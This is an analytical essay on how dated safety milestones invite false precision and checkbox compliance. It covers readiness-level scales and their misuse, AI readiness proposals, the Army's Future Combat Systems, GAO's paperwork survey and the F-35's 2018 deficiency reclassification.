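# When AI safety milestones become deadlines: false precision and checkbox compliance

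## What milestones, gates and readiness levels claim

A milestone is a named point in a plan, often with a stated date for reaching it. Builders of spacecraft and weapons have organised their work around milestones for decades. A safety milestone concerns a protection, a test or a document about risk. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies and governments have begun to set dates for these milestones, such as publishing a safety policy in time for a summit, hiring an auditor by the end of the year or meeting a security goal by a set quarter.

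Much of this planning appears in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers of the most capable AI models state which capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the field, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025. The frameworks commonly include capability thresholds, which require stronger protection once a model crosses them, and security measures to prevent theft of the model. Many of the measures are voluntary, and the update notes that developers still lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk.

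The date set for a milestone is a forecast, which will be wrong if the work turns out harder than expected. When someone later declares the milestone met, they make a claim of fact, and the approaching date can give them a motive to make it even if it is false.

### Milestones, gates and reviews

Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model on 1 June, and its safety policy requires it to meet a security standard first. A well-funded criminal group must not be able to steal the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. "Security standard in place by 15 May" is a milestone. The rule that nobody may release the model until the standard is met is a gate, a decision point at which work may continue only under stated conditions. The exit criterion is the condition itself, written in advance and specific enough to check, for instance that an outside team has spent four weeks trying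 to copy the weights and failed.

A plan can contain any of these without the others. If the company misses the 15 May date and releases the model on 1 June anyway, its plan had a milestone but no gate. A policy that requires only "adequate" security has a gate without a usable exit criterion, so whoever chairs the meeting decides what counts as adequate.

Large public projects use the same vocabulary. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes "stage gates" at which a programme must produce evidence, such as test reports and data analysis, before officials commit more money. NASA's software engineering handbook applies the term "exit criteria" to the review meeting as well, where it means the decisions and actions that people must finish before the review counts as complete.

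A review can be event-driven, held when the work is ready to be judged (in the example, when the outside team has finished its four weeks), or schedule-driven, held because its date has come. American defence guidance favours event-driven reviews. *Technical Reviews and Audits*, from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, contrasts the completion of key events with "arbitrary calendar dates" and tells programmes to update their plans when the actual timing shifts. It also warns that contractors often earn incentive payments for completing a review, so some of the people in the room want to call it complete as soon as possible.

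There is also a reasonable case for scheduling reviews by date. *When Should We Review Product Development Programs?*, an article in the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design, points out that late projects most need a review, but under an event-driven rule their reviews are late too. It suggests calendar reviews for managers with a few big projects, and allows for a mixture of the two approaches. The case for calendar reviews conflicts less with the case for event-driven ones than it seems to, because a fixed review date does little harm if reviewers can still answer "not yet", and becomes harmful only when the date also determines their answer.

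### What a single date leaves out

False precision means stating a date, number or rating more exactly than the evidence allows. Dates are prone to it because they carry no margin of error, so a rough guess looks the same in print as a well-founded forecast.

Suppose the 1 June release depends on five things: the security standard, the dangerous-capability tests, the misuse filters, the outside auditor's report and the monitoring system. The manager of each one says, honestly, that it is 80% likely to be ready in time. A plan made of five likely items looks likely as a whole. But if the five are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are ready is

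0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The chance of meeting the date is about one in three. For an 80% chance of having every item by then, each item would need a chance of about 96%.

Prerequisites are seldom independent, and correlation can considerably change the probability that all five are ready. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared problem, such as a broken computing cluster, that delays all five. For each item to have an overall chance of 80%, its chance without the shared problem must be 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. If the items are otherwise independent, the probability that all five are ready is then 0.9 × 0.889⁵, or about 50%. If the five always succeed or fail together, it rises to 80%. It can also fall below the 33% for independent items. If the five teams compete for one specialist, and exactly one team goes without and finishes late every time, each team can still be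 on time in 80% of cases, but all five are never ready together. Five estimates of 80% are therefore compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 80%, and narrowing that range requires knowing how the items depend on one another.

Positive correlation improves the odds of meeting the date, but it also raises the chance that all five items are late. That chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the items are independent, and slightly over 10% with the shared trouble. A company that ships on the date regardless would then ship with none of its five protections ready about one time in ten.

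Real programmes have far more than five prerequisites. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, write that a typical American warhead modernisation has 30 to 50 major components, and that the first weapon cannot be finished until every component has passed its tests. If each component independently had a 98% chance of being on time, the chance that all of them would be on time would be about 55% for 30 components and about 36% for 50. Planners can publish this probability beside the date, but few do.

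### The nine technology readiness levels

The technology readiness level (TRL), a rating from 1 to 9, is the most widely used way to state how far a technology has developed. According to GAO, a NASA researcher devised a seven-level scale in 1974, but it was not formally defined until 1989. Metcalf and colleagues identify him as Stan Sadin and place the change to nine levels in the 1990s. The Department of Defense began to use TRLs in 1999, according to *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009). Managers have since based multi-million-dollar decisions on the ratings, according to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar).

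The wording below follows the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which credits GAO.

| TRL | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | They have formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | A critical function works, or there is a proof of concept |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | The technology works at laboratory scale |
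| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 8 | The completed system has passed test and demonstration |
| 9 | The system is in operation |

GAO's glossary defines a "relevant environment" as a test setting that simulates the most important and most demanding aspects of real use. Organisations adapt such definitions, and other versions of level 7 require a harder test, with a prototype in the operational environment itself. GAO uses the levels as a gate, and wants a technology to reach at least level 6, preferably level 7, before a programme starts developing a product around it.

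A TRL describes what tests have already shown. GAO says such an assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet cost and schedule goals. The rating also does not show how much effort is still needed, since the step from level 3 to 4 may take a month and the step from 6 to 7 may take ten years.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) form an ordinal scale. They give an order, like places in a race, but the distances between them have no meaning. Level 7 is higher than level 3, but it isn't four units higher, so averaging levels is not valid. Suppose one system has three components at TRLs 9, 9 and 3, and another has all its components at 7. Both average 7, but the first system needs a component that has only reached proof of concept, while every component of the second has worked as a full-scale prototype.

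Which system has the higher average depends on how the levels are numbered, even when the hardware stays the same. An ordinal scale permits any renumbering that keeps the order. If the top level is 12 instead of 9, the uneven system averages 9 and the even one 7. If the top level stays at 9 and the three lowest levels each drop by two, so that 3 becomes 1, the uneven system averages 6.3, below the even one's 7. But the uneven system has the weakest part under every permitted numbering. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, pointed out that averaging and similar operations on TRLs introduce errors, and tried to correct them by estimating properly spaced values for the levels.

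### The System Readiness Level and its critics

A decision-maker at a gate must answer one yes-or-no question and may have dozens of component ratings, so the temptation to combine them is strong. The best-known attempt is the System Readiness Level (SRL), which Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey presented in 2006. They rightly noted that TRLs apply to single technologies, while systems often fail where technologies connect. They cite NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in part because one technology used metric units and another, evaluated separately, used English units. They therefore added an integration readiness level (IRL), also from 1 to 9, for each connection between two technologies.

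The SRL calculation first divides every TRL and IRL by 9, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Each technology counts as connected to itself, with an IRL of 9 before the division. For each technology, the calculation multiplies the TRL of every connected technology by the IRL of that connection, then averages the products. The SRL is the average of these averages.

If every connection in the two systems above is rated a perfect 9, the system with components at 9, 9 and 3 has an SRL of (1 + 1 + 0.33)/3 = 0.78. The system with components at 7, 7 and 7 also has an SRL of 0.78. With perfect integration, the SRL is an ordinary average of the TRLs, so it doesn't show how weak the weakest component is either.

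Edouard Kujawski, then at the Naval Postgraduate School, criticised the index at a defence industry conference in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010). He worked through a system with TRLs of 9, 6 and 6, in which one connection had an IRL of 7 and another had an IRL of 1, the lowest possible. The SRL came to 0.52, a middling score that gave no sign that two of the parts had barely begun to work together. He then added a perfect connection between the first technology and the third. Being joined to a mature technology raised the third technology's own score from 0.59 to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its TRL alone would give it. Kujawski compared the result with the mortgage ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a pool of loans with an acceptable average credit score could contain many borrowers who were likely to default.

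Kujawski's later peer-reviewed paper, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), called matrix operations on ordinal data "meaningless" and objected that several major defence programmes had adopted the index without adequate scrutiny. Brian Sauser had answered the earlier criticism in an e-mail, which Kujawski included in his slides, saying that there were counter-arguments and that the index had been working well for all of the group's customers. That reply defends the index's usefulness but doesn't address the objection to its arithmetic. An index can be useful for getting engineers to discuss their interfaces and still be unfit for deciding whether a project passes a gate.

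Kujawski's own solution was to report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL together, here (6, 1), or to list in a table how many components are at each level. The minimum doesn't show how many components lag, so components at 9, 9 and 3 score the same as components at 3, 3 and 3, although the second system needs far more work. The table shows this difference but doesn't provide a single number. Kujawski conceded that neither method gives an estimate of time or money.

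*Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) tried to fix the mathematics. It proposes four properties that such an index should have and finds that tropical algebra meets them. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking a minimum or maximum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. The paper leaves open whether this would produce a workable index, and adding ratings still treats the levels as evenly spaced. By 2020, GAO had reported that a revised method had been used successfully on several programmes, though its record was much shorter than the TRL's.

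Even a well-chosen summary is unreliable if the ratings behind it are unreliable. Metcalf and colleagues report that contractors for the US nuclear weapons agency had applied the levels inconsistently, which led the agency to tighten its procedure, and raters in the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme openly disagreed.

### Readiness scales for AI

An AI model can also reach level 7 and still fail without warning on inputs unlike its training data, whereas a valve that works in the cold at level 7 will probably work in the cold next year. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) makes this its main objection to using TRLs for military AI.

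The fullest adaptation is an earlier one, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021, a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2022). It sets out ten levels, from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment), with a gated review at each. The head of the laboratory can carry out the level 0 review alone. At level 8, the last decision before deployment, a panel representing everyone with a stake in the product reviews each requirement and its supporting proof. A system's level is that of its lowest part, so the system with components at 9, 9 and 3 would rate 3. The scheme also includes planned returns to a lower level, called "switchbacks", and any change to a component already in use sends it back to level 7 or below. Under this scheme a system can lose readiness, so the date it was declared ready doesn't show whether it still is.

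Browne and Bailey propose five criteria, each a gate with its own minimum: alignment (the system does what its commanders intend and nothing against it), justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. They admit that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement, and suggest that a system meets the threshold if extensive testing has found no violation of certain constraints. That threshold depends on how much testing counts as extensive, and teams on a tight schedule cut testing first.

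*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the newest proposal, is an attempt to unify the others. It defines nine levels by the setting in which a system has been shown to work, then caps the level wherever there is explicit evidence of a gap, for example in the legality of the data. The final level is the lowest of the initial level and any caps. The paper's survey of earlier work includes case studies by Browne and others in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 fell as low as level 1 on a scale that counts AI-specific risks. In *RAIL*'s own scheme, a panel of language models assigns the level from a written description, and any dimension the description doesn't mention counts as neutral. That is reasonable for sorting graduate theses, which is what Vasquez and colleagues tried it on, but at a safety gate it would let a developer get a higher level by omitting gaps from the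 description.

Readiness ratings are now applied to AI governance as well as to the technology. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use on a four-point scale from "speculative" to "currently deployable", where "near-term" means roughly two to three years. The top rating means only that the technical basis exists at a major provider. The completeness of the mechanism is assessed separately. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. This small check suggests that a rating may be off by a step. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates whole countries on six groups of indicators drawn from public information. One indicator is whether a national AI safety institute exists, based on the government documents establishing it. Finding out whether the institute tests anything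 would require other evidence.

In developers' own scales, by contrast, such as the AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels in frontier safety frameworks, a higher level means a more dangerous capability and requires stronger protections, so a developer under time pressure has reason to assign a low one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens these scales to the Safety Integrity Levels of older safety-critical industries, which set how much risk reduction a system must achieve, and notes that engineers have long had reservations about those levels too.

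### Meeting the date without the substance

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This can happen without dishonesty. A finished review is a good sign of a sound design while nobody gains from finishing it. Once payment, promotion or a launch depends on the review, people focus on finishing it, and some of the easiest ways to do so leave the design unchanged. This leads to checkbox compliance, where people produce the required document or perform the required act without achieving its purpose.

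There are five such ways for a safety milestone with a date, and the company with the 1 June release could use any of them.

- Cut the testing short. The outside team gets one week where the plan said four, and reports that it could not steal the weights. The sentence is the same and the evidence is thinner. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 would succeed; after 30 attempts the most one can say is about 1 in 10.
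- Redefine the milestone. The standard changes from keeping out a well-funded criminal group to keeping out an opportunistic amateur, and the existing defences now meet it.
- Reclassify the problem. The team does find a way to copy the weights, and managers move the finding from the list of faults that block release to a list of known limitations.
- Defer or waive the requirement. The model goes out on 1 June with a promise to finish the work by autumn, or a senior official grants an exemption. Formal systems make room for this. The Pentagon rule in DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* obliges programme managers to hold technical reviews "unless waived" through an approval process, and Metcalf and colleagues describe nuclear weapons milestones that programmes passed "with risk" while short of the full requirements.
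- Declare the milestone met on one's own word. The company announces that it has reached the standard, and nobody outside sees the test. GAO's guide tries to close off this route by asking for assessors who sign statements of independence and document the evidence behind every rating.

None of the five is proof of bad faith. A test plan may contain redundant tests, and a requirement may have been a mistake from the start. GAO lists renegotiating the requirement with the user among the proper responses to an immature technology. It helps to find out what changed just before the decision. A lower bar may be right if engineers learned something new about the system. But if the only change was that the date had come closer, meeting the milestone no longer shows what it was meant to show when the planners wrote it.

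## Future Combat Systems and the Pentagon paperwork that followed

The US Department of Defense (DOD) buys major weapons in phases separated by three decision points, called Milestones A, B and C. At each one a senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether a programme may enter its next, more expensive phase. Approval at Milestone A starts work to mature the technologies and reduce their risk. Approval at Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, in which contractors design and test the weapon itself, and approval at Milestone C starts production. In December 2014 the department had 78 major programmes with a total estimated cost of about $1.4 trillion, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015), a study of the paperwork behind these decisions.

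Immature technology causes the most disruption once it passes Milestone B. Before then, a component that turns out heavier than expected mainly delays its own developers. Afterwards, other teams have designed a hull, an engine and a power supply around it, and they must change their work too. GAO therefore wants critical technologies to reach TRL 7 before development starts, under the stricter definition that requires a test in operational conditions. Pentagon policy in the 2000s also preferred level 7 but accepted level 6.

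### Approval in 2003

In May 2003 the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) passed Milestone B with none of its critical technologies at level 7. FCS was the centrepiece of the Army's modernisation. It was meant to equip 15 brigades, about a third of the active force, with new crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles, joined by one information network. The vehicles would have relatively light armour, and much of their crews' protection would depend on using the network to see and hit the enemy first.

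The programme also had a demanding timetable, set by the Army's Chief of Staff at the time. Army officials later told GAO that they did not believe the Army had the resources or flexibility to develop anything so complex that quickly through its usual process. The Army hired Boeing, with Science Applications International Corporation as subcontractor, to manage the programme in an unusually close partnership with the Army.

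In August 2003 GAO warned that many critical technologies were "significantly immature" and that the Army would have to develop them alongside the products that depended on them. The counts below come from Army data in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009).

| Date | Technologies rated | Level 7 or above | Level 6 | Level 5 or below | Share at level 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 52 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 19% |
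| August 2006 | 46 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 76% |
| July 2007 | 44 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 73% |
| January 2009 | 44 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 91% |

At approval, fewer than one technology in five met even the lower standard. The Army expected all of them to reach level 6 by 2006. In September 2006 it predicted that 80% would do so by 2007, but the actual figure was 73%. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that three years into development, the programme still lacked the firm requirements, mature technologies and realistic cost estimate it should have had before it started.

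The number of technologies fell from 52 to 44 because the Army removed some from its assessments. GAO reported in 2008 that some of those removed had been approaching full maturity, which suggests that the Army was not simply dropping the least mature ones to improve the percentage. The share of the original 52 at level 6 or above in January 2009 would be 77% if none of the eight missing technologies had reached that level, and 92% if all of them had.

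The Army also stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6, because its engineers considered any later work to be system integration rather than technology development. GAO disagreed, because fitting a technology into the space, weight and power available in a real vehicle is a large part of reaching level 7. The Army projected that 38 of the 44 technologies would still be at level 6 at the critical design review in 2011. It expected all 44 to be at level 7 or above by the production decision in 2013, though only three had reached that level in almost six years.

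### Army ratings and independent ratings

The Army rated its own technologies, and some of the ratings had little to do with the vehicles it planned to build. It rated the active protection system, meant to stop incoming rockets, at level 6 based on a design it then decided not to use. When it chose a less mature design, it lowered the rating to 5. It rated a system for monitoring soldiers' health as fully mature because Stryker brigades were already receiving it, although nobody had yet built an FCS vehicle to put it in.

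Independent teams reviewed some of the ratings, though not the July 2007 set. In 2007 they lowered the rating of the guidance system for a mid-range munition, then accepted level 6 after the Army supplied more information. In 2008 they questioned three networking technologies that the Army had rated level 6: a vehicle radio, the protocols for a mobile network and a wideband radio waveform. By January 2009 the Army had lowered the protocols and the waveform to level 5 but kept the radio at 6. The office developing that radio had already reported that three of the radio's underlying technologies were too immature for the whole radio to be at level 6.

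The Army rated 37 technologies at level 6 in January 2009, but the reviewers still had to validate 13 of them, so by GAO's count they could have confirmed at most 24. DefenceTalk, a defence news site, quoted an Army general named Thompson as saying that 35 of the 44 technologies were at level 6 and that independent experts had verified this. His figure is well above 24, though he may have been speaking at a different point in the reviews.

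Most of these disputes were over a single level, and the Army sometimes won them. But level 6 was the pass mark, so one level decided whether a technology passed. An assessor whose programme needs a 6 has a reason to round a strong 5 up. The signed statements of independence in GAO's 2020 guide are meant to counter this bias.

### The go/no-go review

In 2006 Congress ordered the Pentagon to hold a go/no-go review of FCS after its preliminary design review, and in 2008 it expanded the list of questions to ten. The Secretary of Defense had to determine whether every critical technology was at level 6 or above, and whether "actual demonstrations, rather than simulations" had shown that the concept would work. Congress also barred most spending on FCS production until it received the results.

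The Pentagon's acquisition chief had set his own criteria for the review in August 2008, shortly before Congress expanded its list. Many were equipment counts, such as 36 small drones operating with a brigade, 22 small ground robots delivered and eight larger drone airframes built without their payloads. Others required the Army to finish an experiment or a software test. GAO accepted that individual items might be useful but noted that none of the criteria addressed whether the FCS concept worked. Tests of how the network scaled had used only 30 radios, but a brigade might need 5,000, and such networks perform worse as radios are added. The Army could have met every delivery target without finding out whether the network would protect the crews.

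Defense Secretary Robert Gates pre-empted the review in April 2009 by proposing to restructure the programme, and the Pentagon cancelled it in June. By then the Army had spent six years and an estimated $18 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), and still did not know whether the concept was viable. The estimated total cost had risen 77%, from $89.8 billion in 2003 to $159.3 billion in 2009 (both in 2009 dollars). The planned time from Milestone B to first operational use had grown from seven and a half years to twelve years and three months.

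Immature technology was only one of the causes. Gates objected that the lightly armoured vehicles did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, a problem that more mature components would not have fixed. Thompson put the overrun at only about 6.5% of the programme's total cost, and attributed the increases to restructurings, larger quantities, new capabilities and inflation, among other things. GAO's totals do not separate these causes, so the 77% rise does not measure the cost of immature technology.

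GAO's reports give better evidence of how starting too early led to extra work. Four of the five software developers that GAO examined had redone work or postponed features because they received requirements late. The small ground robot entered detailed design even though it could run for at most 5.4 hours between battery changes, short of the required six. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of its development money, with the most expensive work still ahead. GAO had seen the same pattern elsewhere, and warned that accepting lower readiness levels in development often increases cost and delay.

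### Certifying maturity by law

Congress also changed the rules for major programmes generally. Section 2366b of title 10 of the US Code, as GAO described it in 2015, required the milestone decision authority to certify before Milestone B that the technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. The certification had to rest on an independent review and assessment. GAO's 2010 report lists new certifications at Milestones A and B among the reforms since FCS began, and notes that they also cover matters such as cost estimates and available funding. FCS was a prominent example, but Congress was also responding to decades of overruns in other programmes.

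The certification makes one official answerable for the claim that a technology is ready, and it also adds paperwork. The programme office first prepares a technology readiness assessment, using the conclusions of a panel of independent experts. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, reviews and approves it. An expert from the military service reviews it next, and then a research and engineering office under the Secretary of Defense makes its own assessment. After that, the milestone decision authority certifies the technology or defers the decision. In GAO's survey these reviews took an average of seven months, partly because they happened one after another, and each could raise new questions for the programme office to resolve.

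The file also contained the certification memorandum, the exit criteria, a promise of full funding, the service's own cost estimate and an independent one, and plans for testing, cybersecurity, corrosion and much else. The Pentagon's original acquisition policy, issued in 1971, was seven pages long. Its rules of November 2013 set 49 information requirements for Milestone B, 44 of which applied again at Milestone C. A programme could cover several requirements in one document, and some requirements, such as the orbital debris report for space systems, applied only to certain weapons.

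Stronger rules did not prevent another early approval. In December 2009, six months after cancelling FCS, the Pentagon approved limited production of drones, sensors, radios and other equipment left over from it. The acquisition chief acknowledged that the network was immature and the equipment had large reliability shortfalls. Pentagon policy required tests of equipment representative of the production models, but the Army had tested substitutes for some items, including the radios. The Pentagon justified the approval as urgent because American troops were fighting two wars and it wanted to field whatever was ready. The acquisition chief ordered further reviews, but he did not specify what the Army had to improve, nor did he make later purchases depend on improvements. GAO warned that the troops might receive unacceptable equipment.

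### GAO's 2015 survey of the paperwork

In the defence law for fiscal year 2014, Congress told GAO to look for steps in weapons buying that had little or no value. GAO surveyed 24 programme managers, 11 whose programmes had been through Milestone B since January 2010 and 13 whose had been through Milestone C. It also surveyed 40 people and offices above them: 25 programme executive officers, the three services' acquisition executives and 12 organisations in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

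Programmes took more than two years on average to complete the whole set of requirements. A single requirement took about a year, half for writing and half for review. The full set took an average of about 5,600 staff days per programme, or about 24 years' work for one person at 230 working days a year. This understates the total effort, because the programmes had no record of how long officials above them spent reading the documents. The effort also varied widely. Two programmes that GAO studied in detail had kept count, and they reported 3,800 and 9,867 staff days.

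In addition to producing the documents, nine programmes that had recently been through Milestone B gave an average of 55 briefings each over slightly more than a year and a half.

GAO asked officials how valuable each requirement was to their organisation's role in the milestone decision. It also asked programme managers how much value the reviews had added to the documents.

| What officials rated | High value | Moderate value | Less than moderate value |
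|---|---|---|---|
| The 49 requirements, rated by all officials surveyed | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| Reviews of the documents, rated by programme managers | 10% | 61% | 29% |

Officials gave high ratings to the acquisition strategy, which sets out how the programme will meet its goals, and to information about technology, cost and testing. The five lowest-rated items included a plan for putting unique identification numbers on parts, which one senior official thought unnecessary because contractors already number them, and a certification under a 1996 law on information technology. The programme executive officers and service acquisition executives were as sceptical of the reviews as the programme managers were, and thought the reviews added high value to less than 10% of the documents.

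A 2011 Pentagon study described the review of acquisition documents as "checkers checking checkers". The most widely quoted figure, 56 organisations at eight levels, is a maximum. It comes from the review of an Air Force acquisition strategy, which some offices saw more than once. Narrower documents went to fewer readers but could still grow during review. One Navy systems engineering plan grew from 100 pages to 243 because staff kept asking for additions, although the senior official responsible for such plans had issued guidance calling for limited, specific information.

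### What the ratings could not measure

The survey measured opinions about usefulness. GAO did not count the errors that reviewers found or compare similar programmes with and without a given review. It warned that the sample was too small and selective to represent all major programmes. The programme managers were also rating checks on their own work. They bore the burden of those checks directly, while much of the benefit of catching a bad programme goes to taxpayers and soldiers.

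Ratings of this kind are particularly unreliable for a check that rarely finds anything. Suppose a review takes 50 staff days per programme, and in one programme out of 20 it catches a fault that would have taken 10,000 staff days to repair. The 20 reviews take 1,000 staff days and save 10,000. Yet 19 of the 20 managers could truthfully report that the review had added nothing. A review can also improve a document before anyone reads it, since people write more carefully when they expect questions.

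These objections do not justify the whole process. The programme executive officers and service executives, who were reviewers themselves, broadly agreed with the managers, and a plan for numbering parts is unlikely to prevent a rare disaster. The objections matter most for the technology readiness assessment and the test plan, where one overlooked fault can affect an entire programme. GAO said it was not questioning the need for readiness assessments, only the amount of process around them.

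### The case for the reviews

In the same report, GAO also gave the case for the requirements. Weapons are expensive and risky, and programme managers and contractors have reasons to be optimistic about what they can deliver. Officials had introduced many of the requirements to fix a known weakness, such as poor cost estimates or immature technology. One of the three service acquisition executives and some senior officials in the Secretary's office said staff reviews helped by making sure documents were adequate before they reached top officials.

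The Pentagon also lacks some of the pressures that discipline private companies. GAO visited Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions, where a milestone decision took a few weeks or months, with one or two levels of review. But their products usually took less than five years to develop, and their managers stood to lose if a product failed in the market. Weapons took 10 to 15 years and Pentagon managers changed frequently, so the person who made an optimistic promise had often left by the time it failed. GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed an oversight process to supply the discipline of the market.

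The strongest evidence against the reviews was that programme results had not significantly improved as oversight increased. Results might have been worse without the reviews, but the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to add another layer. More documents would also leave incentives unchanged, and GAO suggested that these might be the root cause, since programmes often faced few consequences for using money inefficiently.

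Independent reviewers of FCS caught ratings that were too high or poorly supported, which is a good reason to keep independent review. But GAO had reported publicly since 2003 that the programme's technologies were immature. Decision-makers had the information they needed and did not act on it until 2009.

### Faster approval since 2015

Some Pentagon programmes already used a shorter process. For certain classified weapons, the programme executive officer reported directly to a board of senior leaders, and service officials told GAO that a milestone decision generally took two months. Experienced specialists still reviewed the plans before the board met. The companies prepared many of the same documents as the Pentagon but sent only the most important ones to senior management, and their specialists also examined the evidence. In both cases, most of the time saved came from fewer layers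 of approval.

GAO also cited the F-16 fighter and the F-117 stealth aircraft as successes of lighter management. These examples were chosen because they succeeded. FCS is a reason for caution, because the Army gave it a special management arrangement too, to meet an aggressive timetable, and the arrangement did not make the technology mature any faster.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to cut reviews and documents of little value and to test a faster process on a few programmes. GAO has since recorded several changes. In November 2015 Congress moved the power to approve most major programmes from the Secretary's office to the military services, which removed some levels of review. The services adopted an electronic system for reviewing and approving documents within 14 days. An Army review in 2016 found that it could eliminate 17% of the documentation requirements unique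 to the Army. For the pilot programmes, the Army chose a helicopter engine, the Navy a refuelling drone and the Air Force a patrol helicopter.

GAO marked both recommendations as implemented. The pilots were still running in September 2022, and GAO expected full implementation to take several more years, but it judged that starting and sustaining them met the intent of its recommendation. GAO's record describes the steps taken but gives no new figures to compare with the 2015 figures of two years and 5,600 staff days. It also does not show whether programmes with less paperwork were more or less likely to pass a milestone with immature technology.

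The department went further in November 2025, when its head, Pete Hegseth, announced an overhaul of weapons buying aimed mainly at faster delivery. The overhaul replaces programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have more authority to trade cost and performance against time. This could remove a lot of low-value paperwork, since an official who can approve a plan directly does not need dozens of offices to comment on it first.

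It could also weaken the check on maturity. A portfolio executive who is judged on speed has a reason to accept a generous readiness rating, much as the Army did with FCS. The department could drop the parts-numbering plan and most layers of comment but still require someone outside the programme to confirm that the technology works before Milestone B. Leaving that judgement to the executive, whose record depends on the delivery date, would remove the check as well. The Pentagon can also keep the paperwork without the check, as it did in December 2009 when it approved production despite having documented the equipment's problems.

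## The F-35: reclassified defects and readiness declared on a date

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the vertical-landing F-35B for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for the Navy's aircraft carriers. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost of developing and buying the fleet at $485 billion, up from an estimate of $233 billion in 2001. Production started in 2006, before much of the design and testing was done. As a result, flaws that testers found late were often in aircraft the services already owned, and fixing them meant modifying those aircraft as well as the design.

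### Two categories of defect

Test engineers who find a flaw in the F-35 propose a category for it, based on the harm it could do. The testing agencies, the armed services and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme, then agree on the final category. *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to “Complete” Development*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group and persistent critic of the aircraft, gives the definitions. Category 1 flaws may cause death, severe injury or major damage to the aircraft, critically restrict a unit's readiness for combat, or stop the production line. Category 2 flaws "could impede or constrain successful mission accomplishment", so they can still be serious. Officials also rank flaws within each category by priority, such as high or medium.

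A deficiency's category matters most when the programme approaches a milestone. Pentagon rules require a programme to resolve all critical deficiencies before it moves beyond low-rate initial production, the limited manufacturing that goes on during testing, unless the official with milestone authority approves a deviation. In 2018 that official was Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The programme office could therefore spend time and money fixing a flaw, ask Lord to sign off on the risk, or lower the flaw's category, which took only a meeting.

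### The board meeting of 4 June 2018

In January 2018 the F-35 had 111 open Category 1 deficiencies and 855 in Category 2, according to POGO, which cites GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018). On 4 June the programme's Deficiency Review Board moved 19 flaws from Category 1 to Category 2. POGO, which obtained the minutes, reports that ten of the 19 had no plan for correction. It does not say that engineers had fixed any of the other nine.

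The services wanted to begin initial operational test and evaluation, in which military crews try out an aircraft under realistic combat conditions, by 15 September. Programme officials also said development would end that year, and the decision on full-rate production was due in 2019.

In a few cases, the board downgraded a defect because test engineers recommended it. For the other changes, POGO found no apparent justification in the minutes, and three were made "per direction" from the programme's director of engineering, who did not attend.

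One of the 19 concerned the transponder, the radio device that identifies the aircraft to ground controllers. It should automatically switch to emergency mode and transmit 7700, the international distress code, when a pilot ejects, but test teams found that it did not. A pilot had to change the setting by hand before ejecting. Without the signal, hours might pass before anyone knew of the crash. The officials who found the flaw rated it Category 1 "High", the most serious rating. The board changed the rating to Category 2 "High" and indicated no plan to correct the flaw.

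There could be a reasonable argument for that change, such as that a wingman might report the crash, making a long delay less likely. But if the board relied on such an argument, it should have recorded it, because the transponder itself had not improved.

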